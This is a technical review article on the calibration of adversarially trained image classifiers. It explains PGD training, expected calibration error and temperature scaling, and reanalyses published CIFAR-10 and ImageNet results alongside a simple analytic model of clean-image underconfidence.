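# Underconfidence of adversarially trained image classifiers on clean inputs

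## Adversarial training, softmax confidence and calibration

Image classifiers trained adversarially, to make them harder to fool, are usually underconfident on clean (unaltered) images, meaning that their predictions are right more often than the predicted probabilities imply. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) reports this for most of the tested models that were trained against small changes to every pixel. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compares 71 adversarially trained models with conventionally trained ones of the same architectures and reports that the adversarially trained models are generally less confident, even on clean images.

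A classifier's confidence matters when people act on it. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a medical system that passes low-confidence images to a physician. An overconfident classifier lets errors through without review, while an underconfident one sends the physician many images it had classified correctly. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the subject, ranks overconfidence as worse than underconfidence because it gives a false sense of security.

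### Training on worst-case inputs

A change to an image that is too small for a person to notice can make an accurate classifier give a wrong answer. Adversarial training counters this by showing the network such changed images during training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the method as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

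Here x is an image, y its label, θ the network's weights and L the loss, usually cross-entropy (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class). E is the average over the data, δ is a perturbation, and S is the set of allowed perturbations. The inner maximisation is over perturbations that raise the loss, and the outer minimisation is over weights that keep the average loss low under the worst of those perturbations. Standard training is the same problem with δ fixed at zero.

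A norm and a budget, epsilon (ε), define S. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no pixel value may change by more than ε. Under the ℓ2 norm, ε limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, so a few pixels may change a lot if the others barely change. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, Croce and colleagues set the budgets at 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes. For ImageNet, which has a thousand classes and larger images, the ℓ∞ budget is 4/255. The two CIFAR-10 budgets allow very different perturbations. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 pixel values, changes each by only about 2.3/255.

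Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a large network, so training approximates it, most often with projected gradient descent (PGD). One training step in the ℓ∞ case runs as follows.

1. The procedure picks a random starting point within the budget around the clean image.
2. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, holding the weights fixed, and moves every pixel value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
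3. It projects the result back into the allowed set: any value that has strayed too far from the original returns to the nearest permitted one. Steps 2 and 3 then repeat a set number of times.
4. It computes the loss on the final perturbed image, still with the true label, and updates the weights to reduce that loss.

In symbols, steps 2 and 3 are

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

where Π is the projection. For CIFAR-10 Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, on the scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255. A pixel value of 120 may then end anywhere from 112 to 128. If it starts at 125 and the gradient twice points upward, it goes to 127 and then to 129, and the projection returns it to 128.

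Danskin's theorem gives some mathematical support for updating the weights at the perturbed image. If the loss is continuously differentiable, the gradient at an exact inner maximum gives a descent direction for the outer problem. Neither condition holds in practice, since the networks' activation functions have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but Mądry and colleagues found that the adversarial loss still fell steadily.

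In this form of training, the clean image serves only as the centre of the search for a perturbed copy. The loss is computed on that copy, so training affects confidence on clean images only indirectly. It also changes clean accuracy. The widened ResNet (a common convolutional architecture) that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 reached 95.2% after standard training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Because accuracy falls too, a model that starts out calibrated or overconfident becomes underconfident only if its confidence falls by more than its accuracy.

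### Confidence and calibration

The last layer of a classifier with K classes produces K scores, the logits z₁, …, z_K. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The predicted class ŷ is the one with the largest probability, and the confidence p̂ is that probability. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, since adding the same number to every logit changes nothing. The difference between the largest and second-largest logits, called the logit gap, largely determines the confidence. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with K classes, a gap of m puts the confidence between 1/(1 + (K − 1)e⁻ᵐ) and 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). With ten classes and a gap of 2, the confidence is between 0.45, when the other nine logits are equal, and 0.88, when eight of them are far below the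 top two.

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. The formal condition, as Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, state it, is

P(ŷ = y | p̂ = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1

so that of all images with confidence 0.8, 80% should have the right label. Stricter definitions require every one of the K probabilities to be accurate. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) argues that the weaker condition is enough for uses that need a single number, such as rejecting doubtful predictions, and most work on adversarially trained models measures only that.

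No finite test set has enough images at each exact confidence to check the condition directly. The usual remedy is to sort predictions into M bins by confidence and compare, within each bin Bₘ, the average confidence conf(Bₘ) with the fraction correct acc(Bₘ). The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of images in each bin:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

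where |Bₘ| is the number of images in the bin and n the total. A reliability diagram plots the same quantities, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. A perfectly calibrated classifier lies on the diagonal. Points above the diagonal mean underconfidence, because accuracy there exceeds confidence, and points below it mean overconfidence. One classifier can have both, at different confidence levels. The diagram has a blind spot, though: it does not show how many images each bin holds, so a conspicuous deviation may concern a handful of them.

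Suppose a classifier labels 100 images. Its confidence is 0.70 on 60 of them, and 51 of those predictions are right. Its confidence is 0.95 on the other 40, and 39 of those are right.

| Images | Confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Accuracy minus confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.70 | 51 | 0.85 | +0.15 |
| 40 | 0.95 | 39 | 0.975 | +0.025 |
| All 100 | 0.80 (mean) | 90 | 0.90 | +0.10 |

Both bins lie above the diagonal. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.025 = 0.10, which equals accuracy minus mean confidence because accuracy exceeds confidence in both bins. Suppose a second classifier has the same confidences but gets only 33 of the 60 and 37 of the 40 correct. Its accuracy is 0.70 and it is overconfident in both bins, but its ECE is also 0.10. An ECE alone cannot show that a model is underconfident, because the formula uses the absolute value of each gap.

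The ECE estimate also depends on how the images are binned. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, whereas Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins with equal numbers of images, so small differences between ECE values from different papers mean little. Minderer and colleagues also show that, for a squared version of ECE, the finite-sample estimate is biased, and that above 50% accuracy the bias grows as accuracy falls. This should make adversarially trained models look slightly worse calibrated in comparison with standard models, which are more accurate on clean images.

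Some of the literature defines these terms differently. Grabinski and colleagues define overconfidence as the mean confidence on wrong predictions, and underconfidence as the mean of one minus the confidence on right predictions. In the example above, overconfidence is 0.725 and underconfidence is 0.192. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier scores above zero on both measures if it is ever unsure. Weighting overconfidence by the error rate and subtracting underconfidence weighted by the accuracy gives the usual gap between mean confidence and accuracy, which here is 0.10 × 0.725 − 0.90 × 0.192 = −0.10. A model can therefore be "less over-confident" in this sense just by being less sure of everything, without being better calibrated.

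### Temperature as a sign of direction

Temperature scaling divides all logits by a single positive number T before the softmax:

p̂(T) = maxₖ exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Setting T = 1 leaves the logits unchanged. A T below 1 widens the differences between logits and raises confidence, while a T above 1 does the opposite. For example, if the top logit among ten classes is 2 above the other nine, which are tied, the confidence is 0.45. Setting T = 0.5 doubles the gap to 4 and raises the confidence to 0.86. Accuracy stays the same because the order of the classes doesn't change.

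Practitioners choose T on held-out labelled images, normally by minimising the cross-entropy. Unlike ECE, the fitted value shows the direction of miscalibration. The original model was underconfident overall if the best T is below one, and overconfident if it is above one. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace the idea to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 used the inverse of T to test the calibration of two-class predictions. Cox wrote that when the fitted inverse was above one, the probabilities had the right pattern but "do not vary enough".

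A single T summarises the direction of miscalibration over all images and can hide differences between them. If the 100 images in the example had only two possible classes, the bin at 0.70 would need a T of about 0.49 to reach its accuracy of 0.85, and the bin at 0.95 would need about 0.80. Both values are below one and so indicate underconfidence, but no single T corrects both bins exactly. If a model is underconfident in some bins and overconfident in others, T could be near one even when the ECE is well above zero, so fitted temperature and ECE are most informative together.

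### Standard networks as the point of comparison

For several years the common view was that standard networks are overconfident. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues compared a 5-layer LeNet, a design from the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, and its ECE was 16.5% against the LeNet's 4.9%. They argued that once a large network classifies nearly every training image correctly, it keeps lowering its training loss by raising its confidence. Late in the ResNet's training, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the cross-entropy on the same test images got worse. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) also describes a clearly overconfident network, which needed a temperature of 1.9.

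That pattern depends on how the network was trained. Label smoothing, for instance, takes some of the target probability away from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all classes, so a network that fits the targets perfectly still has confidence below one. Minderer and colleagues found that most of the model families they examined were slightly overconfident on clean ImageNet images. EfficientNet-NoisyStudent was the only strongly underconfident family and the only one trained with label smoothing. They then trained a single architecture with varying amounts of smoothing and concluded that smoothing shifts confidence much as a temperature does, but is not tuned for calibration.

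The reversal is more widespread among recent standard models. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA on ImageNet and found all three underconfident on clean images. ConvNeXt was more accurate than an older Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but had a higher ECE (0.094 against 0.038). The newer models differ from their predecessors in architecture, pretraining and regularisation, so the comparison does not show which change is responsible. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of training data. Among matched convolutional networks, those trained on the larger ImageNet-21k had roughly half the calibration error of those trained on ImageNet-1k, but the measure is unsigned, so it does not distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence.

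Standard models can also be underconfident on clean images, so any estimate of how much underconfidence adversarial training adds depends on the standard model chosen for comparison. Grabinski and colleagues trained a standard counterpart for each architecture in their collection, which rules out architecture as an explanation for differences within a pair. However, they trained all the counterparts without external data, even where the robust model had used it, so some pairs also differ in training data.

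## How confident these models are on clean images

Most evidence on clean-image confidence comes from surveys of already trained models. Most of the CIFAR-10 evidence comes from models in RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers with a library for downloading them. Its maintainers measure each model's accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, so that entries are comparable.

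Three surveys seem to disagree about how well calibrated robust models are. Croce and colleagues found them much worse calibrated than a standard one, Grabinski and colleagues found them better calibrated, and Hesse and colleagues found them slightly worse. The results differ mostly because the surveys compare against different standard models and score calibration differently.

### Calibration error on CIFAR-10

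In 2021 the RobustBench library held 39 CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ∞ perturbations. Croce and colleagues computed the expected calibration error (ECE) for a large set of them and got an average of 21%, against 4% for a standard model. They also found the temperature that minimised each model's ECE (not its cross-entropy). For most of the robust models it was below one, which indicates underconfidence. Only the standard model and a model by Ding and colleagues, whose training maximises the margin, were overconfident. Rescaling closed much of the gap between robust and standard models, and models trained against ℓ2 perturbations could be better calibrated even before rescaling.

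One outlier, a model by Pang and colleagues, had an ECE of 70%. Excluding it would lower the average only to about 20%, if the average covers all 39 models.

The 21% figure is for a collection of models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training on a given network. All the models were variants of ResNet or WideResNet, but they differed in size, in training loss and in whether they had extra training images. Some had aims besides robustness, such as a compact network or training that takes less computation. The leaderboard also excluded randomised classifiers and those that run an optimisation at test time. The comparison includes only one standard model, so it doesn't show how much ECE varies among standard models.

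Grabinski and colleagues dealt with that last problem by pairing robust models with standard counterparts. They took 71 robust models from the leaderboard's ℓ∞ entries: 49 for CIFAR-10, 17 for CIFAR-100 and 5 for ImageNet. For the CIFAR architectures, they trained the standard counterparts with plain cross-entropy for up to 125 epochs and kept the checkpoint from the epoch with the best validation accuracy. The same settings worked poorly on ImageNet, so they used standard models from timm, a library of pretrained networks.

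The pairs are less closely matched than the design suggests. Averaging the accuracies in the paper's appendix gives 86.9% for the robust CIFAR-10 models and 92.2% for the standard ones, but the robust model is more accurate in 10 of the 49 pairs. One robust WideResNet-70-16, which had extra training data, reached 92.2%, while its standard counterpart reached 87.9%. Some of the standard models are therefore less accurate than standard training can make them.

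Grabinski and colleagues plotted each model's mean confidence on correct predictions against its mean confidence on wrong ones. Robust models generally had lower confidence on both, apart from a few outliers whose unusual architectures gave low confidence with or without adversarial training. In their terms, robust models have less over-confidence (mean confidence when wrong) and more under-confidence (mean shortfall from 1 when right). They plotted distributions of confidence rather than reliability diagrams, so their figures do not directly show how accurate the models are at each confidence level.

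They also reported a mean clean ECE on CIFAR-10 of 0.19 (standard deviation 0.15) for the robust models and 0.67 (standard deviation 0.12) for the standard ones. The robust figure is close to the 0.21 that Croce and colleagues found, but the standard figure is about 17 times their 0.04. The two collections overlap, so the agreement on robust models is only partly an independent confirmation.

### A limit on overconfidence

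A simple bound helps in judging these numbers. Take a bin in which the classifier is overconfident. Its gap is the bin's mean confidence minus its accuracy. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so the gap is at most 1 minus the accuracy, which is the error rate within that bin. Weighting by bin size and adding up over the overconfident bins gives

Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · (conf(Bₘ) − acc(Bₘ)) ≤ Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · (1 − acc(Bₘ)) ≤ overall error rate

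A classifier that is overconfident in every bin cannot have an ECE above its error rate, because confidence cannot exceed 1. At 95% accuracy the limit is 0.05, which the classifier reaches only if it is completely certain of every prediction. Underconfidence can produce a much larger ECE. Confidence in a ten-class problem can fall as low as 0.1, so at 95% accuracy the ECE could in principle reach 0.85.

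If a model's ECE is larger than its error rate, the excess must come from underconfident bins. The same holds for averages over many models, so the published means can be tested this way. The error rate for the models of Croce and colleagues is an estimate. The overlapping collection of Grabinski and colleagues has a mean error of 13.1%, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives a mean accuracy of 87.5% for the 98 CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models in a newer version of the leaderboard. For the single standard model, the table uses an assumed accuracy of 95%, which is typical of standard networks on CIFAR-10.

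| CIFAR-10 models | Mean error rate | Mean ECE | Smallest possible contribution of underconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, Croce and colleagues | about 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Robust, Grabinski and colleagues | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Standard, Croce and colleagues | about 0.05 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Standard, Grabinski and colleagues | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.59 |

The values in the last column are minimums. Overconfidence could account for the rest of the ECE only if the models were certain of nearly everything, and robust models clearly are not. If the robust models of Croce and colleagues were underconfident in every bin, their mean confidence would be about 0.87 − 0.21 = 0.66. A standard model with 95% accuracy and an ECE of 0.04 that was overconfident in every bin would have a mean confidence of 0.99. On those assumptions, the robust models' accuracy is 8 percentage points lower than the standard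 model's, and their mean confidence is 33 points lower.

### The unexplained figure for standard models

The last row of the table cannot be an ordinary ECE of overconfident models. An ordinary ECE of 0.67 at 92% accuracy would require a mean confidence of about 0.4 or less, but Grabinski and colleagues describe their standard models as highly confident in all their predictions, right and wrong. They also trained the models with plain cross-entropy, which gives no reason to expect such low confidence.

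Their definition of calibration error leaves some room for another reading. It has an exponent p:

ECEₚ = ( E[ |confidence − accuracy at that confidence|ᵖ ] )^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the ordinary ECE. A larger p gives more weight to large gaps, and as p grows without limit, the formula approaches the largest gap at any confidence level. Grabinski and colleagues do not state which p or how many bins they used.

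A similar bound holds for values of p above 1. Every gap lies between 0 and 1, so raising it to the power p cannot increase it, and the limit for an overconfident classifier becomes the error rate to the power 1/p. With a mean error rate of 0.078, the limit on the mean is 0.28 for p = 2, and the smallest whole number p that allows a mean of 0.67 is 7. The largest gap in any single bin could well be 0.67, because a bin may hold only a few images. But if the table reports largest gaps, the 0.19 for robust models is also a largest gap, and its closeness to the 21% of Croce and colleagues is a coincidence.

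On images perturbed with PGD, the standard models' reported ECE is 0.68, almost the same as the 0.67 reported on clean images. Standard models get most attacked images wrong, and when nearly every prediction is wrong, the ordinary ECE is roughly the mean confidence, so 0.68 is plausible there. On clean images, where 92% of predictions are right, the gap between confidence and accuracy should be far smaller. Since the reported value hardly changes while accuracy collapses, it may be the mean confidence on wrong predictions rather than a calibration error. This is a guess. The formulas and appendices do not settle which quantity the table contains, so the 0.67 remains unexplained.

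The disputed number should therefore not count as evidence that adversarial training improves calibration. Elsewhere in the paper, Grabinski and colleagues note that adversarial training does not reliably improve calibration, particularly on clean images. Their finding that robust models are less confident in both their correct and incorrect predictions does not depend on that number.

### Less overconfident and underconfident at once

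That finding is compatible with the underconfidence that Croce and colleagues measured. Consider two invented models with accuracies typical of CIFAR-10.

| | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Mean confidence when right | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Mean confidence when wrong | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Mean shortfall from 1 when right | 0.01 | 0.28 |
| Mean confidence over all images | 0.98 | 0.68 |
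| Mean confidence minus accuracy | +0.03 | −0.19 |

Grabinski and colleagues measure over-confidence only on wrong predictions, which are a small share of the total. By this measure, the robust model is much less over-confident than the standard model, at 0.45 against 0.80. Over all predictions, the robust model is underconfident by 19 points, while the standard model is overconfident by only 3. The robust model's ECE is therefore at least 0.19, because ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. Most of the robust model's calibration error comes from the 87% of images it classifies correctly.

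Lower confidence on mistakes is useful to the extent that it separates them from correct answers. Someone who accepts only predictions with confidence above 0.9 would probably accept fewer of the robust model's mistakes, but also far fewer of its correct answers. A lower cut-off could fix that if mistakes still have lower confidence than correct answers.

Grabinski and colleagues measured how well confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones using the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. On clean CIFAR-10 images, a standard WideResNet-28-10 scored 0.93 and a robust one by Carmon and colleagues scored 0.88. A standard PreActResNet-18 scored 0.90 and a robust one by Rebuffi and colleagues scored 0.85. Averaged over their whole CIFAR collection, confidence separated right from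 wrong predictions on clean images about equally well for robust and standard models, so the robust models' lower confidence does not, on average, make their mistakes on these images easier to spot.

### ImageNet and the choice of standard model

The evidence on ImageNet is thinner and harder to interpret. As part of a study of 326 networks, Hesse and colleagues compared 11 adversarially trained models with standard models of the same or closely similar architecture. The adversarially trained models had a mean accuracy of 0.74 and a mean calibration error of 0.0068, compared with 0.82 and 0.0056 for the standard models. If adversarial training had no effect on calibration, a difference in calibration error at least this large would occur by chance more than one time in ten (p between 0.1 and 0.2).

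These errors look much smaller than the CIFAR-10 figures because they are on a different scale. Hesse and colleagues take the geometric mean of the ECE and the adaptive calibration error, which checks the probabilities of every class separately. With a thousand classes, nearly all of those probabilities are close to zero, and so are the gaps between them and the observed frequencies. A standard ResNet-152 has an ECE of about 0.05 but a combined score of 0.0023. The combined score alone is not enough to recover the ECE of the 11 pairs, and it has no sign to separate underconfidence from overconfidence.

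Six of the 11 standard entries are ConvNeXts, and Hekler and colleagues found a ConvNeXt underconfident on clean ImageNet images even without adversarial training. Two of the ConvNeXts appear twice because two groups trained robust versions of them, so the 11 pairs are not fully independent. If the standard models are already underconfident, a slightly higher calibration error in the robust models could mean that adversarial training lowers confidence a little further relative to accuracy. However, the error is unsigned, so it doesn't show whether the robust models are underconfident or overconfident.

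Across all 326 networks, Hesse and colleagues found no significant correlation between adversarial robustness and calibration error (rank correlation 0.07). This is weak evidence about the effect of adversarial training, because most of the networks were not adversarially trained and differed in robustness for other reasons.

Hesse and colleagues noticed that their result conflicted with that of Grabinski and colleagues, so they tried to reproduce the earlier one. They compared a standard ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50-2 with robust versions of the same architectures by Salman and colleagues, this time using the plain ECE. The standard models averaged 0.27 and the robust ones 0.09, the reverse of their own result. They concluded that the earlier finding holds for a small pool of ResNets but not for a broad and diverse set of models.

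Pool size is not a convincing explanation. ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50-2 are also among the 11 pairs, and there both architectures have a higher error in the robust version:

| Architecture | Combined error, standard | Combined error, robust |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.0021 | 0.0037 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 0.0023 | 0.0027 |

The plain ECE values conflict too. In another comparison in the same appendix, five standard networks (ResNet-18, -34, -50, -101 and -152) have a mean ECE of 0.04, or 0.20 in total. The three standard networks in the re-run total 0.82. If ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 were the same trained networks in both comparisons, their ECEs would sum to at most 0.20, and the WideResNet-50-2 would need an ECE of at least 0.62, which is implausible for a network with an accuracy of 0.78. The re-run probably used different trained weights for at least some of the architectures.

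The accuracies that Hesse and colleagues list for the three standard architectures imply a mean error rate of about 0.25. Overconfidence alone cannot produce an ECE above the error rate, so it cannot explain all of the reported 0.27. It could explain most of it only if the networks were nearly certain of every prediction, including the quarter that they got wrong. The standard networks were more likely substantially underconfident.

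A newer training recipe could have caused it. Recent recipes often include label smoothing or other techniques that hold confidence down, and libraries distribute several sets of weights under one architecture's name. Torchvision, a widely used model library, offers both original and improved-recipe weights, and Bunzel used the original ones. Someone who downloads a "standard ResNet-50" may get either. This explanation of the re-run is an inference from the numbers.

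Hesse and colleagues also showed how much the training recipe can affect ECE. They measured it for the same five ResNets after training with A1 and A2, two recipes by Wightman and colleagues that combine long training, heavy data augmentation and a loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question.

| ImageNet networks | Mean ECE |
|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50-2 | 0.088 |
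| Standard, five ResNets | 0.040 |
| Standard, five ResNets, A1 recipe (600 epochs) | 0.085 |
| Standard, five ResNets, A2 recipe (300 epochs) | 0.103 |
| Standard, the three networks in the re-run | 0.272 |

The apparent effect of adversarial training on calibration error depends on which models the robust ones are compared with. It appears to double the error compared with the ordinary ResNets, make no difference compared with the A1 models, and help slightly compared with the A2 models. It looks like a large improvement only when compared with the three networks in the re-run. The robust models are the same in every comparison, though the architectures do not match exactly across the rows.

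In the ImageNet part of their survey, Grabinski and colleagues reported a higher ECE for the standard baselines than for the five robust models, but it is similarly unclear which version of the standard ResNet-50 they used for the ECE. One of their tables gives its accuracy as 76.1%, which matches the original recipe, while another gives 80.4%, which matches the A1 version in the list of Hesse and colleagues. The standard baselines also had the highest mean confidence on wrong predictions, which fits the original recipe better.

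On CIFAR-10, there is fairly strong evidence that adversarial training against ℓ∞ perturbations harms calibration on clean images. The adversarially trained models have a large average ECE, their temperatures are below one, and their error rates are too low for overconfidence to explain the ECE. On ImageNet, it is unclear whether adversarial training harms or improves calibration. The 11 pairs are weak evidence of harm, and the apparent evidence of benefit depends on standard networks that were probably underconfident themselves.

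### Newer robust models

The CIFAR-10 surveys are several years old, and the models have changed since then. The version of the leaderboard that Bunzel analysed has 98 CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models and 30 for ImageNet, compared with 39 and 5 in the library that Croce and colleagues described in 2021. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models have a mean clean accuracy of 93.7%, compared with a typical accuracy of about 87% in the earlier collections. Higher accuracy would make underconfidence worse if confidence stayed the same. But the newer models also differ in training data and architecture, so the old average of 21% may not describe them well.

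Bunzel compares accuracy only. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, come closer to a controlled study of confidence. They trained two architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with seven adversarial methods, using the same data augmentations and three random seeds for each. They measured how well confidence ranks predictions, based on how many errors remain when a classifier rejects its most uncertain predictions. Two of the methods had almost the same clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 (85.1% and 85.0%) but scored 2.79 and 3.48 on the main measure, where lower is better. So robust models with nearly equal accuracy can differ in how useful their confidence is for ranking predictions. But ranking scores stay the same if every confidence shrinks without changing the order, so we cannot tell from them whether the newer methods leave a model underconfident.

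## Why training on worst-case inputs lowers confidence on clean ones

Cross-entropy training pushes a classifier's confidence toward its accuracy on the training inputs. In adversarial training, those inputs are perturbed images, which are harder to classify than clean ones. A network whose confidence matches its accuracy on perturbed images will therefore tend to be underconfident on clean ones, where it is right more often. The effect can be shown in a problem with a single feature, where every quantity can be calculated.

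### One feature and two classes

Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let x be normally distributed with mean yμ and variance σ². The classifier's log-odds for class +1 are s·x for some slope s, so its probability for that class is 1/(1 + e^(−s·x)). With unlimited data, cross-entropy is lowest when the classifier gives the true probabilities, which follow from the ratio of the two densities:

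log [ p(x | +1) / p(x | −1) ] = [ (x + μ)² − (x − μ)² ] / 2σ² = 2μx/σ²

Standard training therefore gives s = 2μ/σ².

Now suppose an adversary who knows the label can move each x by up to ε, where ε is smaller than μ. For any positive slope, the adversary does the most damage by moving x the full distance towards the other class, to x − yε. The attacked inputs are still normal with variance σ² in each class, but their means are μ − ε and −(μ − ε). The same calculation gives s = 2(μ − ε)/σ². If ε were as large as μ, the best slope would be zero and the classifier would assign each class a probability of 50% on every input.

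On clean inputs the correct slope is still 2μ/σ². Dividing the log-odds by a temperature T divides the slope by T, so the temperature that restores calibration on clean inputs is the ratio of the two slopes:

T = (μ − ε)/μ = 1 − ε/μ

With μ = 1.5, σ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the slope falls from 3 to 2 and T is 2/3. An input at x = 1 belongs to class +1 with probability 95.3%, but the adversarially trained classifier gives that class only 88.1%.

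| | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 3 | 2 |
| Accuracy on clean inputs | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Mean confidence on clean inputs | 93.3% | 89.5% |
| Accuracy on attacked inputs | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Mean confidence on attacked inputs | 89.0% | 84.1% |

Each classifier is calibrated on the kind of input it trained on. The standard classifier is overconfident on attacked inputs by about 5 points, and the adversarially trained one is underconfident on clean inputs by about 4 points. Both classifiers have the same accuracy because the decision boundary stays at zero.

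The adversarially trained classifier is underconfident on clean inputs because removing the attack raises its accuracy by about 9 points but its mean confidence by only about 5. Without the attack, each input moves back by 0.5 towards its own class. Inputs already on the correct side of the boundary gain confidence, but inputs that remain on the wrong side lose some, which partly cancels the gain.

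### Linear classifiers with many features

*Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2021) derives the optimal slope for any number of features. It considers two normal classes with means μ and −μ (now vectors) and a shared covariance matrix Σ. The best classifier under attack is linear, with weights w = 2Σ⁻¹(μ − z), where z is the shift that the optimal adversary applies. With one feature, w is the slope 2(μ − ε)/σ². The exponent in the printed formula for the classifier's output is missing a minus sign. The paper does not give the temperature, but it can be derived from these results in one more step.

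For a linear classifier, the margin of an input is y(w·x), which is positive when the classifier is right. This step uses the fact that the worst perturbation within the budget ε lowers every margin by the same amount, ε‖w‖*, which Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2022) also rely on in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*. The dual norm ‖w‖* is the largest change in w·x that a perturbation of size one can cause. It is the sum of the absolute weights for an ℓ∞ budget and the Euclidean length of w for an ℓ2 budget.

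The attack thus lowers the mean margin from w·μ to w·μ − ε‖w‖* and leaves its variance unchanged. As in one dimension, the correct log-odds are proportional to the mean margin, so

T = 1 − ε‖w‖*/(w·μ)

This holds for any direction of w, provided that training has chosen the length of w to minimise the loss on attacked inputs.

With several features, adversarial training can also lower clean accuracy. If the example has 100 additional weak features, all independent and each with mean 0.1y and variance 1, a standard classifier uses them all and reaches 96.4% accuracy, with equal mean confidence. An ℓ∞ adversary with a budget of 0.5 can reverse the sign of each weak feature's mean, so the best robust classifier uses only the original feature. Its clean accuracy is 93.3%, about 3 points lower, and its mean confidence is 89.5%, about 7 points lower. Robust networks on CIFAR-10 also show a drop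 in accuracy and a larger drop in confidence.

### How far the argument generalises

The first half of the argument does not depend on normal distributions. Frank and Niles-Weed (2022), in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification*, treat adversarial training as a game between a learner who picks a function and an adversary who picks perturbations. They prove that neither side loses by moving first, for any two-class data and a broad class of losses that includes two-class cross-entropy. It follows that a function that minimises the adversarial loss also minimises the ordinary loss on the optimally attacked data. For cross-entropy, such a function gives the true class probabilities for that data, so the ideal robust classifier is calibrated on optimally attacked inputs. The theorem assumes that the learner can pick any function and has the full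 data distribution, whereas a real network can represent only some functions and is trained on a finite sample.

A classifier that is calibrated on attacked inputs can also be calibrated on clean ones. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2020) describes a problem with only two possible inputs, 0 and ε, which belong to different classes. The adversary can change either input into the other. If the inputs occur 30% and 70% of the time, the best classifier under attack gives 70% to the more common class at both. It misclassifies every input of the rarer class, so its clean accuracy is also 70%. The classifier has lost much of its accuracy and confidence, but it is perfectly calibrated on clean inputs. A classifier calibrated under attack is underconfident on clean inputs only if its accuracy rises more than its confidence when the attack is removed.

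Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, reach underconfidence by a different route. They also assume two classes and unlimited data. Let z be the true probability of a class at some input, and let β be the amount by which an attack can change the classifier's probability. They find that adversarial training gives the clean input the probability

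α = z − β(2z − 1)

With z = 0.95 and β = 0.1, the classifier outputs 0.86. For small β, the output is always closer to one half than the true probability is, so it has higher entropy (it is more spread out over the classes).

The derivation's weakness is that it holds β fixed, whereas adversarial training tends to reduce β by making the output vary less around each image. For an input that certainly belongs to one class, z is 1 and the formula gives 1 − β. A network whose output did not change within the budget would have β = 0 and could be fully confident. The formula describes how much confidence is lost at a given sensitivity to attack, but not how much sensitivity remains after training.

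### What the simple model omits

The formula for T can give an invalid temperature when there are ten classes. Wu, Wang and Chen (2024), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, adversarially trained a ResNet-18 that classified 82.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and 48.8% under AutoAttack. In the one-feature model, these accuracies would require μ to be 0.94 standard deviations and ε to be slightly more, which makes T negative. With two classes, a classifier that is right less than half the time would do better by reversing its answers, but with ten classes 48.8% is far above chance. The one-feature model therefore explains the direction of the effect but cannot predict the temperature of a particular network.

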